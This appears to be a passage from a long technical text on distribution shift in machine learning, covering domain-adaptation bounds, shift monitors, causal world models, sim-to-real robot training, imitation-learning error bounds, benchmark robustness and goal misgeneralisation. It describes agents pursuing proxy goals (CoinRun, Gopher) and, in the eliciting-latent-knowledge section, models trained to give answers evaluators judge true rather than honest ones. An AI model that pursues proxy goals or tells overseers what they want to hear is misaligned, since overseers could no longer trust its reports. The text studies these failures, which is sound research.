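The left side is the error rate in the target, which the developer wants to know. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the error rate in the source, which the developer can estimate from labelled source data alone.

The second term depends on a distance d between the source and the target. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and d is twice the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs. Estimating d requires images from both places but no labels. In practice, a developer can approximate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The worse this classifier does, the smaller the estimated distance.

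The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both source and target, and good results on the source are no reason to expect good results on the target. Measuring λ requires labels from the target, because λ includes the target error, so developers usually have to assume that it is small.

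To prove the formula, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most ½ d, and their source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these inequalities gives the formula.

Estimating d from a limited number of images adds another term to the guarantee. With 100,000 unlabelled images from each place, 95 per cent confidence and a very simple family of classifiers (one whose VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, is 10), that term is about 0.2. The guarantee therefore allows an extra 20 percentage points of error even if the places do not differ.

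Suppose the office's new rule about half-full cans reverses the right answer for 30 per cent of cans. The images do not change, so d is zero. But any classifier must be wrong about each of those cans under either the old rule or the new one, so λ is at least 0.3. A robot that was wrong about 2 per cent of cans under the old rule will be wrong about 28 to 32 per cent under the new one, and a monitor that checks only the images cannot detect the increase.

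Suppose the rule stays the same but the office replaces all its carpets, so that every image has a new background. If H includes classifiers that respond to carpet, two of them may agree on every old image and disagree on every new one. In that case ½ d is 1, and the formula allows any error rate. Yet if the robot's classifier ignores the carpet, its error rate doesn't change. The formula gives only an upper limit on error, so a high value doesn't predict harm.

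### Small shifts with large costs

Error rates also count every mistake equally. Suppose one kind of case causes a loss of 10,000 whenever it occurs, and all others cause none. If its frequency rises from 1 in 10,000 cases to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss per case rises from 1 to 10. The usual measure of how far a distribution has moved is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of cases, which ranges from 0 to 1. Here it is only 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009. The shift to the new carpets scores 1, because none of the old images can recur, but it may cause no loss.

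The change in expected loss is at most the total variation multiplied by the gap between the largest and smallest possible losses. In this example the limit is 0.0009 × 10,000 = 9, which equals the increase. A small shift is therefore reassuring only if the worst possible loss is small. The increase is also easy to miss, as with rare driving scenarios, because even at the higher rate a run of 1,000 cases has a 37 per cent chance of including no high-loss cases.

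Distance also did not predict harm in hospital data. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model that looks for tumours in microscope images. They took reference images from three hospitals with the same type of scanner and compared them with images from two hospitals with other scanners. By Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure, images from the first of these two hospitals were about 130 times as far from the reference as a random sample of the reference images, and images from the second were about 270 times as far. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one, fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital but rose slightly at the second.

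The model's average confidence fell at the first hospital and rose at the second, so Guan and Zhou propose confidence as a better warning sign. The study repeated each comparison on 20 batches of images, all from the same two hospitals. Two hospitals are enough to show that distance can mislead, but they are weak support for a rule about confidence.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from models that classify the rows of a table using labelled examples supplied with the question. Across 14 datasets, some shifts reduced accuracy and others did not. The researchers built a monitor whose signal grew with the loss of accuracy, not with the size of the shift. They also tested a version of one model that its makers had trained to withstand drift. The shift remained harmful on every dataset where it had been harmful before, and on three datasets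 the special training made the results measurably worse.

The size of a planning agent's prediction errors is also a poor guide to whether its plans will succeed. A world model is a network that predicts what will follow an action, so that a planner can compare actions before taking one. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), mild visual changes sharply reduced most models' planning success. Yet in a block-pushing task, successful and failed plans had largely overlapping prediction errors, even under strong shifts. A small error about the block's edge can ruin the push even when a large error about the table's colour would not.

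### What an agent must know to cope with every shift

A sufficiently capable agent might work out what to do in new conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model records which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict what happens when something outside the model forces a variable to a new value. The theorem measures an agent's success by its regret, which is how much less expected utility it gets than the best possible policy would.

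The shifts in the theorem are local interventions. Each changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or adding a constant. A shift can also be a random mixture of such changes. If an agent has zero regret under all these shifts, then for almost all decision problems an observer could reconstruct the exact causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility, using only the policies the agent adopts. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstructed model is approximate. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

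The reconstruction works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. In a version of the office robot example without the camera, the robot gains 1 for picking up rubbish and loses 1 for taking a can in use. It should pick up a can if the probability p that the can is rubbish exceeds one half. If the robot is then told that, with probability q, a colleague has swapped the can for one in use, the probability of rubbish becomes (1 − q)p. If the robot stops picking up cans when q reaches 0.375, an observer can deduce that p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

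The observer then sends people into the room and repeats the exercise. If the robot now stops at q = 0.2, p has fallen to 0.625, so the robot's choices reflect a causal effect of people on cans. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* extends this intuition by induction: the agent must account for whatever affects its utility directly, then for whatever affects those things, and so on.

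Here, "learned a causal model" means that the agent's policies, taken together, contain the same information as the model. The agent need not store anything that looks like a diagram. In the San Francisco crash, Cruise's planning software lacked one causal link, from the Nissan to where the pedestrian would end up. An agent without that link could not have low regret under every shift in the Nissan's position.

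Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any such shift, provided the agent knows what the shift is. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, and has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

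### Will more capable agents close the gap?

The theorem partly supports this hope. Training that rewards success across many different environments also rewards learning how they work, and an agent that has learned this can use it for other goals. But the proof assumes an agent that already copes with every shift, so it gives no reason to think that a larger model, or one with higher scores on familiar tasks, will do so.

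More training data may not help either. If two things always occur together in the data, either may cause the other, and more examples of the same kind often won't show which. The right response to a shift can depend on the direction of causation. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, however strong its incentive to learn one.

An agent can be good at many tasks without being robust to many environments. *General agents contain world models* (2025) includes a companion theorem about agents that can pursue many new goals in one unchanged environment. These agents must also have learned a model, but only of what follows their actions, and that model may leave the causal relations among other variables undetermined. So even if an agent can book flights, write software and run a spreadsheet, we can't infer from this what it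 would do if the spreadsheet's figures changed meaning.

Several conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem are hard to meet in practice. The agent has to do well under local interventions on every variable in its environment, including interventions that make a one-in-a-million event certain, but developers test only a handful. Wibowo and colleagues classified the tests in 11 studies of robust or adaptive agents and found none that changed the observation mechanism or the implementation of the policy, though they chose the studies as illustrations and did not survey the field. The theorem also doesn't cover some shifts, such as the arrival of a kind of object for which the model has no variable, and it assumes that the agent's utility function stays fixed.

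The original proof assumed that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, which is true of a weather forecast but not of a robot. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed that assumption, so it is no longer a good reason to dismiss the result.

The most important condition for false assumptions is that somebody tells the agent which shift has occurred. Unannounced shifts are harder, so an agent that copes with them needs at least as much knowledge. But a good causal model alone won't reveal that a shift has happened. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the weather using reports from a station whose wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A capable system that learns of the fault ignores the gauge and estimates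 the wind from the other measurements. Until it learns of the fault, it may understand how a jammed gauge behaves and still report no wind during a gale.

Asking an agent what it believes isn't a sure remedy. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge true. Such training could still produce an honest agent, but developers can't assume that a system with an accurate model will tell them when their own model is wrong.

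### Planning while identifying the shift

If nobody announces the shift, the agent can treat it as one more unknown. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, start from a standard framework for planning when the agent can't see the whole state of its environment. Such an agent keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. They extend the belief to pairs of a state s and a candidate shift σ. After action a and observation o′, the new belief is

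b′(s′, σ) ∝ P(o′ | s′) · Σₛ b(s, σ) · P(s′ | s, a; σ).

For each candidate shift, the agent predicts the next state as if that shift had occurred, then gives more weight to the pairs that fit what it observed.

Suppose the robot from the first section doesn't know whether its battery is good or old, and starts out treating the two as equally likely. It does know that a search on low charge succeeds nine times in ten with a good battery and two times in ten with an old one. After one failed search, the probability that the battery is old rises from one half to eight ninths, but a robot that always recharges never gets this evidence. With the rewards used earlier, always searching beats always recharging only if the robot is at least about 75 per cent sure that the battery is good. If it can search until the first failure and recharge from then on, 58 per cent is enough, because a wrong guess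 then leads to only one rescue.

Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, even with the extra unknown, the value of the best plan over a fixed number of steps is still a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. Standard planning algorithms depend on this property, so a planner can use the same kind of method as before. The result is theoretical, without experiments. Planning still takes substantial computation because each candidate shift adds another copy of the state space to track.

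The observations may also be consistent with more than one shift. If a fair coin starts to land heads three times in four, something may be turning half the tails into heads, or it may be turning all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. Both produce the same results, so the difference is irrelevant to predicting the next toss, but it matters to anyone who wants to repair the mechanism.

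The agent can identify only the shifts on its list. If the office robot's charge gauge is faulty but its list contains only a good battery and an old one, each failed search makes the robot more confident that the battery is old.

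## Robots that leave the conditions they were trained in

A robot that learns in a simulator has practised only in the conditions its simulator can produce. Many developers train robots there anyway, because reinforcement learning takes a huge amount of practice and an untrained robot falls over a lot. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, faster than real time, without breaking any of them. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to produce walking controllers. Simulator training has also produced drones that beat human champions in races.

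### Where simulators differ from the world

Simulators usually treat objects as rigid and let them touch at a few points, because computing how a rubber sole deforms and slips is slow. According to *Physical AI* (2026), small differences in contact between foot and ground can change a humanoid's whole-body motion. For robot hands, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists gaps between gear teeth, friction that holds a joint still until the motor pushes hard enough, and motors that respond late as differences between simulation and reality.

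Simulators also tend to assume that a joint produces the commanded torque (turning force) instantly. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) expresses part of the resulting error as a ratio. Let I and D be the inertia and damping of the simulated joint, J and d those of the real one, and s the frequency of the motion. The relative error in the joint's response is

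ΔP(s) = (I·s + D) / (J·s + d) − 1.

For very slow motions this approaches D/d − 1, so only damping matters, and for very fast ones it approaches I/J − 1, so only inertia matters. If the real joint has twice the simulated damping and the same inertia, it responds half as much as predicted to slow commands and almost exactly as predicted to fast ones. Engineers who check the simulator only against quick movements would miss the damping error. Friction and outside loads have further effects that this ratio does not include.

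Delay matters more the faster a robot moves. If a foot swings at 2 metres a second and the command to stop it arrives 20 milliseconds late, the foot travels an extra 4 centimetres.

Sensor noise is hard to simulate because real errors persist from one reading to the next. Many simulators add a fresh random error to each reading, and a policy can learn to average those errors away, because the mean of 100 independent readings is ten times as accurate as one. But if a shiny floor shifts every depth reading the same way, averaging doesn't remove the error. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* also points to batteries, which simulators rarely model. Their voltage drops under load, so the motors are weakest when the robot needs a sudden burst of force.

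Training can make such errors worse. If a simulated floor returns slightly more energy than it absorbs, a gait that exploits this earns more reward, so training will favour it.

### Domain randomisation

Developers can measure the real robot and correct the simulator, which engineers call system identification. For whatever they can't measure, or expect to vary, they often use domain randomisation:

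1. They choose uncertain quantities, such as friction, payload and motor strength, and set a range for each.
2. The simulator draws new values from these ranges for each training episode.
3. Training looks for the single policy with the highest average reward over all the draws.
4. The developers install that policy on the robot and leave it fixed.

If μ is one set of drawn values, p is the distribution they come from and M_μ is the resulting environment, the goal of training is to find the policy π that maximises the average of V(π, M_μ) over p.

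The method assumes that real conditions lie inside the simulated ranges, or at least affect the robot much as some simulated combination does. The second, weaker assumption explains much of the method's success. A simulator may contain no wet leaves, but a rigid floor with low friction can be close enough. Frey and colleagues note that policies trained with rigid bodies have coped well with difficult terrain.

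It also assumes that one policy can perform acceptably across the whole range. Frey and colleagues describe the result as an average solution that doesn't fit any particular robot or place exactly. A robot that has practised on ice and carpet may walk with short, careful steps on both.

A robot's policy can work badly even in a condition it was trained on, if that condition was rare in training. Suppose the designers of the can-collecting robot train it with a good battery 80 per cent of the time and an old one 20 per cent, and its policy has no memory. Always searching then gives the higher average reward, as it does whenever the share of good batteries is above about 75 per cent. A robot with an old battery would therefore often need rescuing.

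### Estimating the conditions while running

A robot with a memory can do better, because it can treat a failed search as a sign of an old battery and start to recharge. Online adaptation applies the same idea to walking. *RMA* (2021) introduced a well-known version, Rapid Motor Adaptation.

The simulator provides the exact friction, payload and other conditions. A network compresses them into a short list of numbers, z, and the walking policy learns to choose actions from z, the robot's current state and its previous action. The real robot has no access to z, so the developers train another network, the adaptation module, to estimate it from the recent history of states and actions. As *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024) explains, this is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator supplies both the history and the true z. On the robot, the policy uses the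 module's estimate instead.

If a leg moves less than it normally does in response to the policy's command, the robot may be carrying a load. The module doesn't have to recognize that the cause is a load, since z only has to contain the information the policy needs to walk.

This assumes that the conditions detectably affect the robot's recent movements and don't change too fast. In the original experiments, the policy chose actions 100 times a second and the module updated its estimate 10 times a second. A robot that steps onto ice could therefore take about ten actions using an estimate made on dry ground. Adaptation removes the need for one compromise gait, but the module learned only from simulated conditions within a range that the developers chose, and an unfamiliar condition may produce a wrong estimate.

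Nobody can yet say in general where these policies stop being safe. Frey and colleagues call certifying walking controllers an open problem and report a large gap between what robots can do in practice and what engineers can formally guarantee.

### A humanoid hanging from a crane

A developer may never think to vary a condition as basic as contact with the ground during training. In July 2025 Cix Liv of REK, a robot-fighting company, posted a video of a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robot hangs from a small crane, starts to thrash its arms and legs, and brings the crane down. According to Futurism's *I'm so sorry*, Liv explained that the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground.

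This explanation comes from the owner, and the reports include no data to check it against. Futurism raised the possibility of a publicity stunt, and Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, wrote that nobody had independently verified the clip. The reports also disagree about which model the robot was. Futurism thought it was a G1, while Ngo and Fox News' *Viral rogue robot sparks new AI safety fears* called it an H1. Fox News also placed the scene in a Chinese factory, although Futurism described Liv as based in San Francisco. Unitree did not reply to Fox News before publication.

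The explanation is at least mechanically plausible. A balancing policy corrects a tilt by pushing a foot against the ground, which pushes back. When the robot is hanging from a rope, the same command swings the leg and jerks the body. The sensors may then register more tilt, and the policy responds with another correction.

Manufacturers' instructions also require ground contact. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 User Manual*, from Unitree's German distributor, tells operators to lower the robot until its feet touch the ground and its body is stable before they switch on the walking mode. AgiBot's *Startup Guide*, for another company's humanoid, has a similar rule for its balancing mode. These declared boundaries rely on the operator to observe them. The H1 manual also tells developers to suspend the robot before entering the mode in which they run their own software, so a hanging robot looks normal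 just when someone might start the wrong policy.

The explanations for similar videos are even less well supported. In a clip from May 2025, an H1 thrashed on a tether, and New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeated speculation that the robot had registered a fall because it was hanging by its head. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a later case in which a G1 fell during a show in China and hit a man who had tried to catch it. A man who says he works for another robot maker blamed training that rewards standing up again no matter what. If he's right, the policy may have modeled the floor accurately and still assumed that nobody was within reach.

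### Changing one thing at a time

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and most learn from demonstrations. Developers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The best models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by barely visible amounts.

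Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one condition at a time in *LIBERO-Plus*. The table gives success rates in per cent. The first three rows come from their paper, the ABot-M0 scores from *RoboSeed* (2026), and the last row from *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces the ΔWAM model.

| Model | Original | Camera angle | Starting pose | Lighting | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 26.8 |
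| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 61.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 81.5 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 83.9 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 91.2 |

The 2026 models were tested on the finished benchmark, which has a slightly different mix of cases from the one used for the first three rows, so only large differences between rows are informative. For example, OpenVLA-OFT and ΔWAM perform about equally well in the original setting and when the camera angle changes, but their scores differ by 59 points when the starting pose changes.

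Some of the camera tests made larger changes than the "modest" ones Fei and colleagues describe, moving the camera up to twice as far away or as much as 75 degrees around the scene. A person could still do the task from there, but it is unreasonable to expect that of a robot calibrated for one fixed camera.

*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) explains why changes in geometry hurt performance more than changes in lighting. Many models express each movement in coordinates fixed to the room. If the camera or the arm starts somewhere else, the same grasp needs different coordinates, but dimmer lighting doesn't change them. A model that used local coordinates reached 69.7 per cent under camera changes and 66.0 per cent under new starting poses.

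More varied training helps a robot handle the kinds of variation included in that training. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs from altered scenes. Its score under camera changes rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but its score under new starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

A model may score well on reworded instructions because it ignores them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the training instruction had always been to pick up alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the model tended to go for the soup. It had apparently learned what to pick up from the look of the scene. Zhou and colleagues found similar behavior in a model that made its usual movement when the instruction was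 a string of random letters, and closed its gripper on empty air after they removed the bottle it normally grasped.

A model can also be robust to wording for a better reason, which is that a separate planner interprets the instruction before the part that controls the arm receives anything. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes such a system. Rewording the instruction did not lower its score, but moving the camera reduced it from 88.6 to 9.8 per cent.

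Zhou and colleagues found that models relied on remembered positions too. When objects were moved far enough, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 90 per cent on the standard tasks to zero, while the stronger π0.5 still had a success rate of 38 per cent on one group of tasks.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark that covers more of the path from sensor to motor, tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, leaving the models with a third of their original success rate on average. They kept 39 per cent of it when the reported position of the gripper was noisy and 48 per cent when commands arrived late. For every model, delaying commands did more harm than dropping some of them, plausibly because a late command fits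 a position the arm has already left.

Averages also obscure large differences between models and between types of change. Motion blur left one model with 2 per cent of its original success rate and another with 69 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two-thirds of its success rate under other changes of wording, but almost none when the instruction included competing, irrelevant content. So text can disrupt a model even if the model makes little use of it as an instruction.

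Real-world changes also happen together. Suppose a camera change and a lighting change each leave a model with 80 per cent of its normal success rate. If the effects multiplied, both together would leave 64 per cent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found lower success rates than multiplying the separate effects would predict.

All these scores come from simulation, and they count unfinished tasks, most of which would hurt nobody. A robot that stops and a robot that grips whatever is now where the bottle used to be both score zero, although the second is more worrying.

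### How a policy causes its own shift

Wibowo and colleagues note that a robot's learned policy can reach situations that its training data barely cover, even when the environment hasn't changed.

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy a demonstrator's actions, for example from recordings of a person steering a robot arm that carries a cup over a table. A competent person keeps the cup away from the table's edge, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do when the cup is close to falling off. If a small error by the policy moves the cup there, the policy is more likely to make another error.

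Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the standard bound on the damage in 2010. It applies to a task with T steps, where each step has a loss between 0 (fine) and 1 (a complete failure). On the states the demonstrator visits, the policy picks a wrong action at step t with probability ε_t, and these probabilities average ε.

Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the demonstrator would do, so it sees the same kinds of states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. After that the data guarantee nothing, and in the worst case the policy fails at that step and every later one, which costs at most T − t + 1. The expected extra cost is then at most

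Σₜ ε_t · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ ε_t = εT².

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10. If the robot recovered immediately from each mistake, it would lose only the steps on which it erred, an average of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

The figure of 10 can occur. Suppose the policy makes a mistake on the first step one time in ten and never afterwards. Its average error rate is 0.001, but one run in ten fails for all 100 steps. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the worst case is roughly 5. In either case, a developer who tests the policy only on recorded demonstrations will see 99.9 per cent accuracy.

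### DAgger

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers first train a policy on demonstrations, then let it run and record the states it reaches. The demonstrator labels each state with the correct action. The developers add these labeled states to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

The error rate ε now refers to states the policy itself reaches, including by mistake. Over T steps, the policy makes εT mistakes on average. If the demonstrator could recover from any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most u, the expected total extra cost is at most uεT, which is 0.1 in the example when u is 1. The proof also assumes that some policy can imitate the demonstrator well on all the collected states, and that there are enough rounds of training to get close to it.

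The bound grows linearly only if the robot can recover from its mistakes. If it has dropped a glass, knowing the correct action for the next state doesn't restore the glass. In that case u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

DAgger is awkward with a human demonstrator, who has to say how to move a joint without feeling the result while a half-trained policy controls a real machine. It's easier in a simulator, where the demonstrator can be another policy. Developers often train a teacher policy that has information no real robot would have, such as exact friction, and then train a student policy to copy it using only the robot's own sensors.

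### What newer theory changed

The quadratic bound keeps ε fixed as tasks get longer. But longer demonstrations also contain more examples, so ε should fall. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra account for this by bounding δ, the probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. The expected loss is at most δ times the largest possible loss in one run. For n demonstrations and N candidate policies, they prove that standard training with logarithmic loss (which penalises a policy for giving the demonstrated action a low probability) brings δ down to about log(N)/n, however long the task is.

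In the example, δ is at most 0.1. If the task grows to 1,000 steps and ε stays at 0.001, the old bound is 1,000, so every step could fail. If δ stays at 0.1 because the longer demonstrations supplied more data, the bound is 100. Loss then grows in proportion to T even without DAgger. The result assumes a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, a policy that uses the same rule at every step, and candidate rules that include the demonstrator's own. Under these conditions, interactive methods like DAgger have no general advantage, although they can still help in particular problems.

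The assumption that a policy can copy its demonstrator exactly fails for robots. A policy can exactly match a choice between left and right but not a joint angle, so the robot departs from the demonstrator at the first step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie prove that a smooth, deterministic policy trained only on demonstrations can make larger errors in use than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the robot's own physics damps out disturbances and the demonstrator behaves smoothly. The demonstrations don't determine how the policy responds just off the demonstrated path, and a wrong response there can push the robot further away. If an error grows by 10 per cent a step, a thousandth of a millimetre becomes about 14 millimetres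 after 100 steps.

The theorem does not rule out every remedy. Developers can collect demonstrations that deviate more widely, so that the data include recoveries. They can also use policies the theorem does not cover, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, as OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 already do.

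## Skills that carry over to a new context when the goal does not

An agent in unfamiliar conditions may lose its skills, or it may keep them and use them to do the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in the same agent. The agent was rewarded in training for visiting coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order it had to discover. An expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the bot and received repeated penalties, even though it could observe them.

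The second failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new context but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The reward was correct throughout, and the agent scored worse on it than if it had stood still. An agent that exploits a badly written reward, by contrast, scores well on that reward.

Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if its behaviour achieves that goal well, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. They count a failure as a problem with the goal only if the system could still do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little further tuning; otherwise, the problem is lost skill.

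### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments designed to produce this failure. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform video game with levels generated by a program. The character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

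The researchers put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so a raw success rate can mislead. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.5 per cent.

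The agent was trained with PPO, which produces an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it in 114 runs and kept moving right through it every time. The critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

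The fact that the agent went through the wall also suggests that it had a wrong goal rather than a false belief. If it had run past the coin only because it wanted coins and assumed they were always at the end, it would have had no reason to go through the wall, since there had never been a coin beyond it.

In this game, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often, and more randomisation helped further.

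Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish lost skill from a wrong goal. They compare how probable a recorded path is for an agent pursuing some reward and for a device following fixed reflexes. On a small grid, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place came from an agent, and 0.07 for a wandering path. However, they had constructed the paths to fit each category, and the calculation becomes intractable in larger environments.

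### Which goal an agent picks up

Sometimes an agent's own success takes it out of its training conditions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, even though shields had never earned it a reward. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had spent time without monsters during training, and they behaved almost exactly as intended.

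Incidental details can influence which of several possible goals an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents in similar mazes usually generalised by shape instead.

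Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek one object, or one object and then another, and had each agent choose between the two objects in 276 pairs. The agents mostly had consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, although training had not required this. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for checking, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Brown and Young could also predict much of this from an agent's training history, which is encouraging, although a maze with a dozen possible training goals is very different from a commercial system.

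### Proxy-distinguishing shifts

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give these cases a common mathematical form. Let R be the true goal and R′ a proxy goal, such as "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". They classify each level, meaning each situation the agent can face:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for R′ is also optimal for R. A CoinRun level with the coin at the end is an example.
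- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for R′ falls short of the best possible value under R by more than C.

A proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when distinguishing levels make up a larger share of deployment (β) than of training (α). The shift is dangerous when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, that policy may pursue the proxy everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment it can lose more than βC. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a policy within 0.01 of the best average in training can lose more than 0.9 in deployment. The theorem shows only that training may stop at such a policy, because it doesn't model which policies training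 is more likely to produce.

Their remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. Minimax regret training minimizes a policy's largest regret on any level, where regret is the shortfall from the best value achievable on that level. In the basic version of the theory, a policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret everywhere. Any policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and on every mixture of levels it could encounter in deployment.

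In practice, an adversary searches for levels where the agent has high regret and adds them to training, so developers don't have to guess which proxy goal the agent has learned. If a mouse in a maze has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually is, mazes with the cheese elsewhere produce high regret, and the adversary selects more of them.

The researchers tested this in three small grid worlds. Ordinary domain randomisation produced the right goal in two of them only when about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing levels, and in the third it needed about 1 per cent. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination worked in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

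That combination benefited, though, from computing the best achievable score on each level exactly, which is rarely possible outside a toy world. The practical alternative is to use the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the agent almost never scored highly by chance on levels with few chests, so this approach underestimated regret, and one regret-based method did worse than domain randomisation. The adversary also has to be able to reach distinguishing levels, so when the original distribution contained none, the method worked only if the adversary's edits could create them.

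The guarantee also assumes that developers can train the agent in the situations that matter and that the reward is correct there. Both assumptions are reasonable for cheese in a maze but doubtful for a rare event that the designers never considered.

### Language models

Shah and colleagues demonstrated an early case in a language model using only a prompt, with no further training. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an arithmetic expression. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It could do the sum, but all ten examples were also consistent with always asking a question first.

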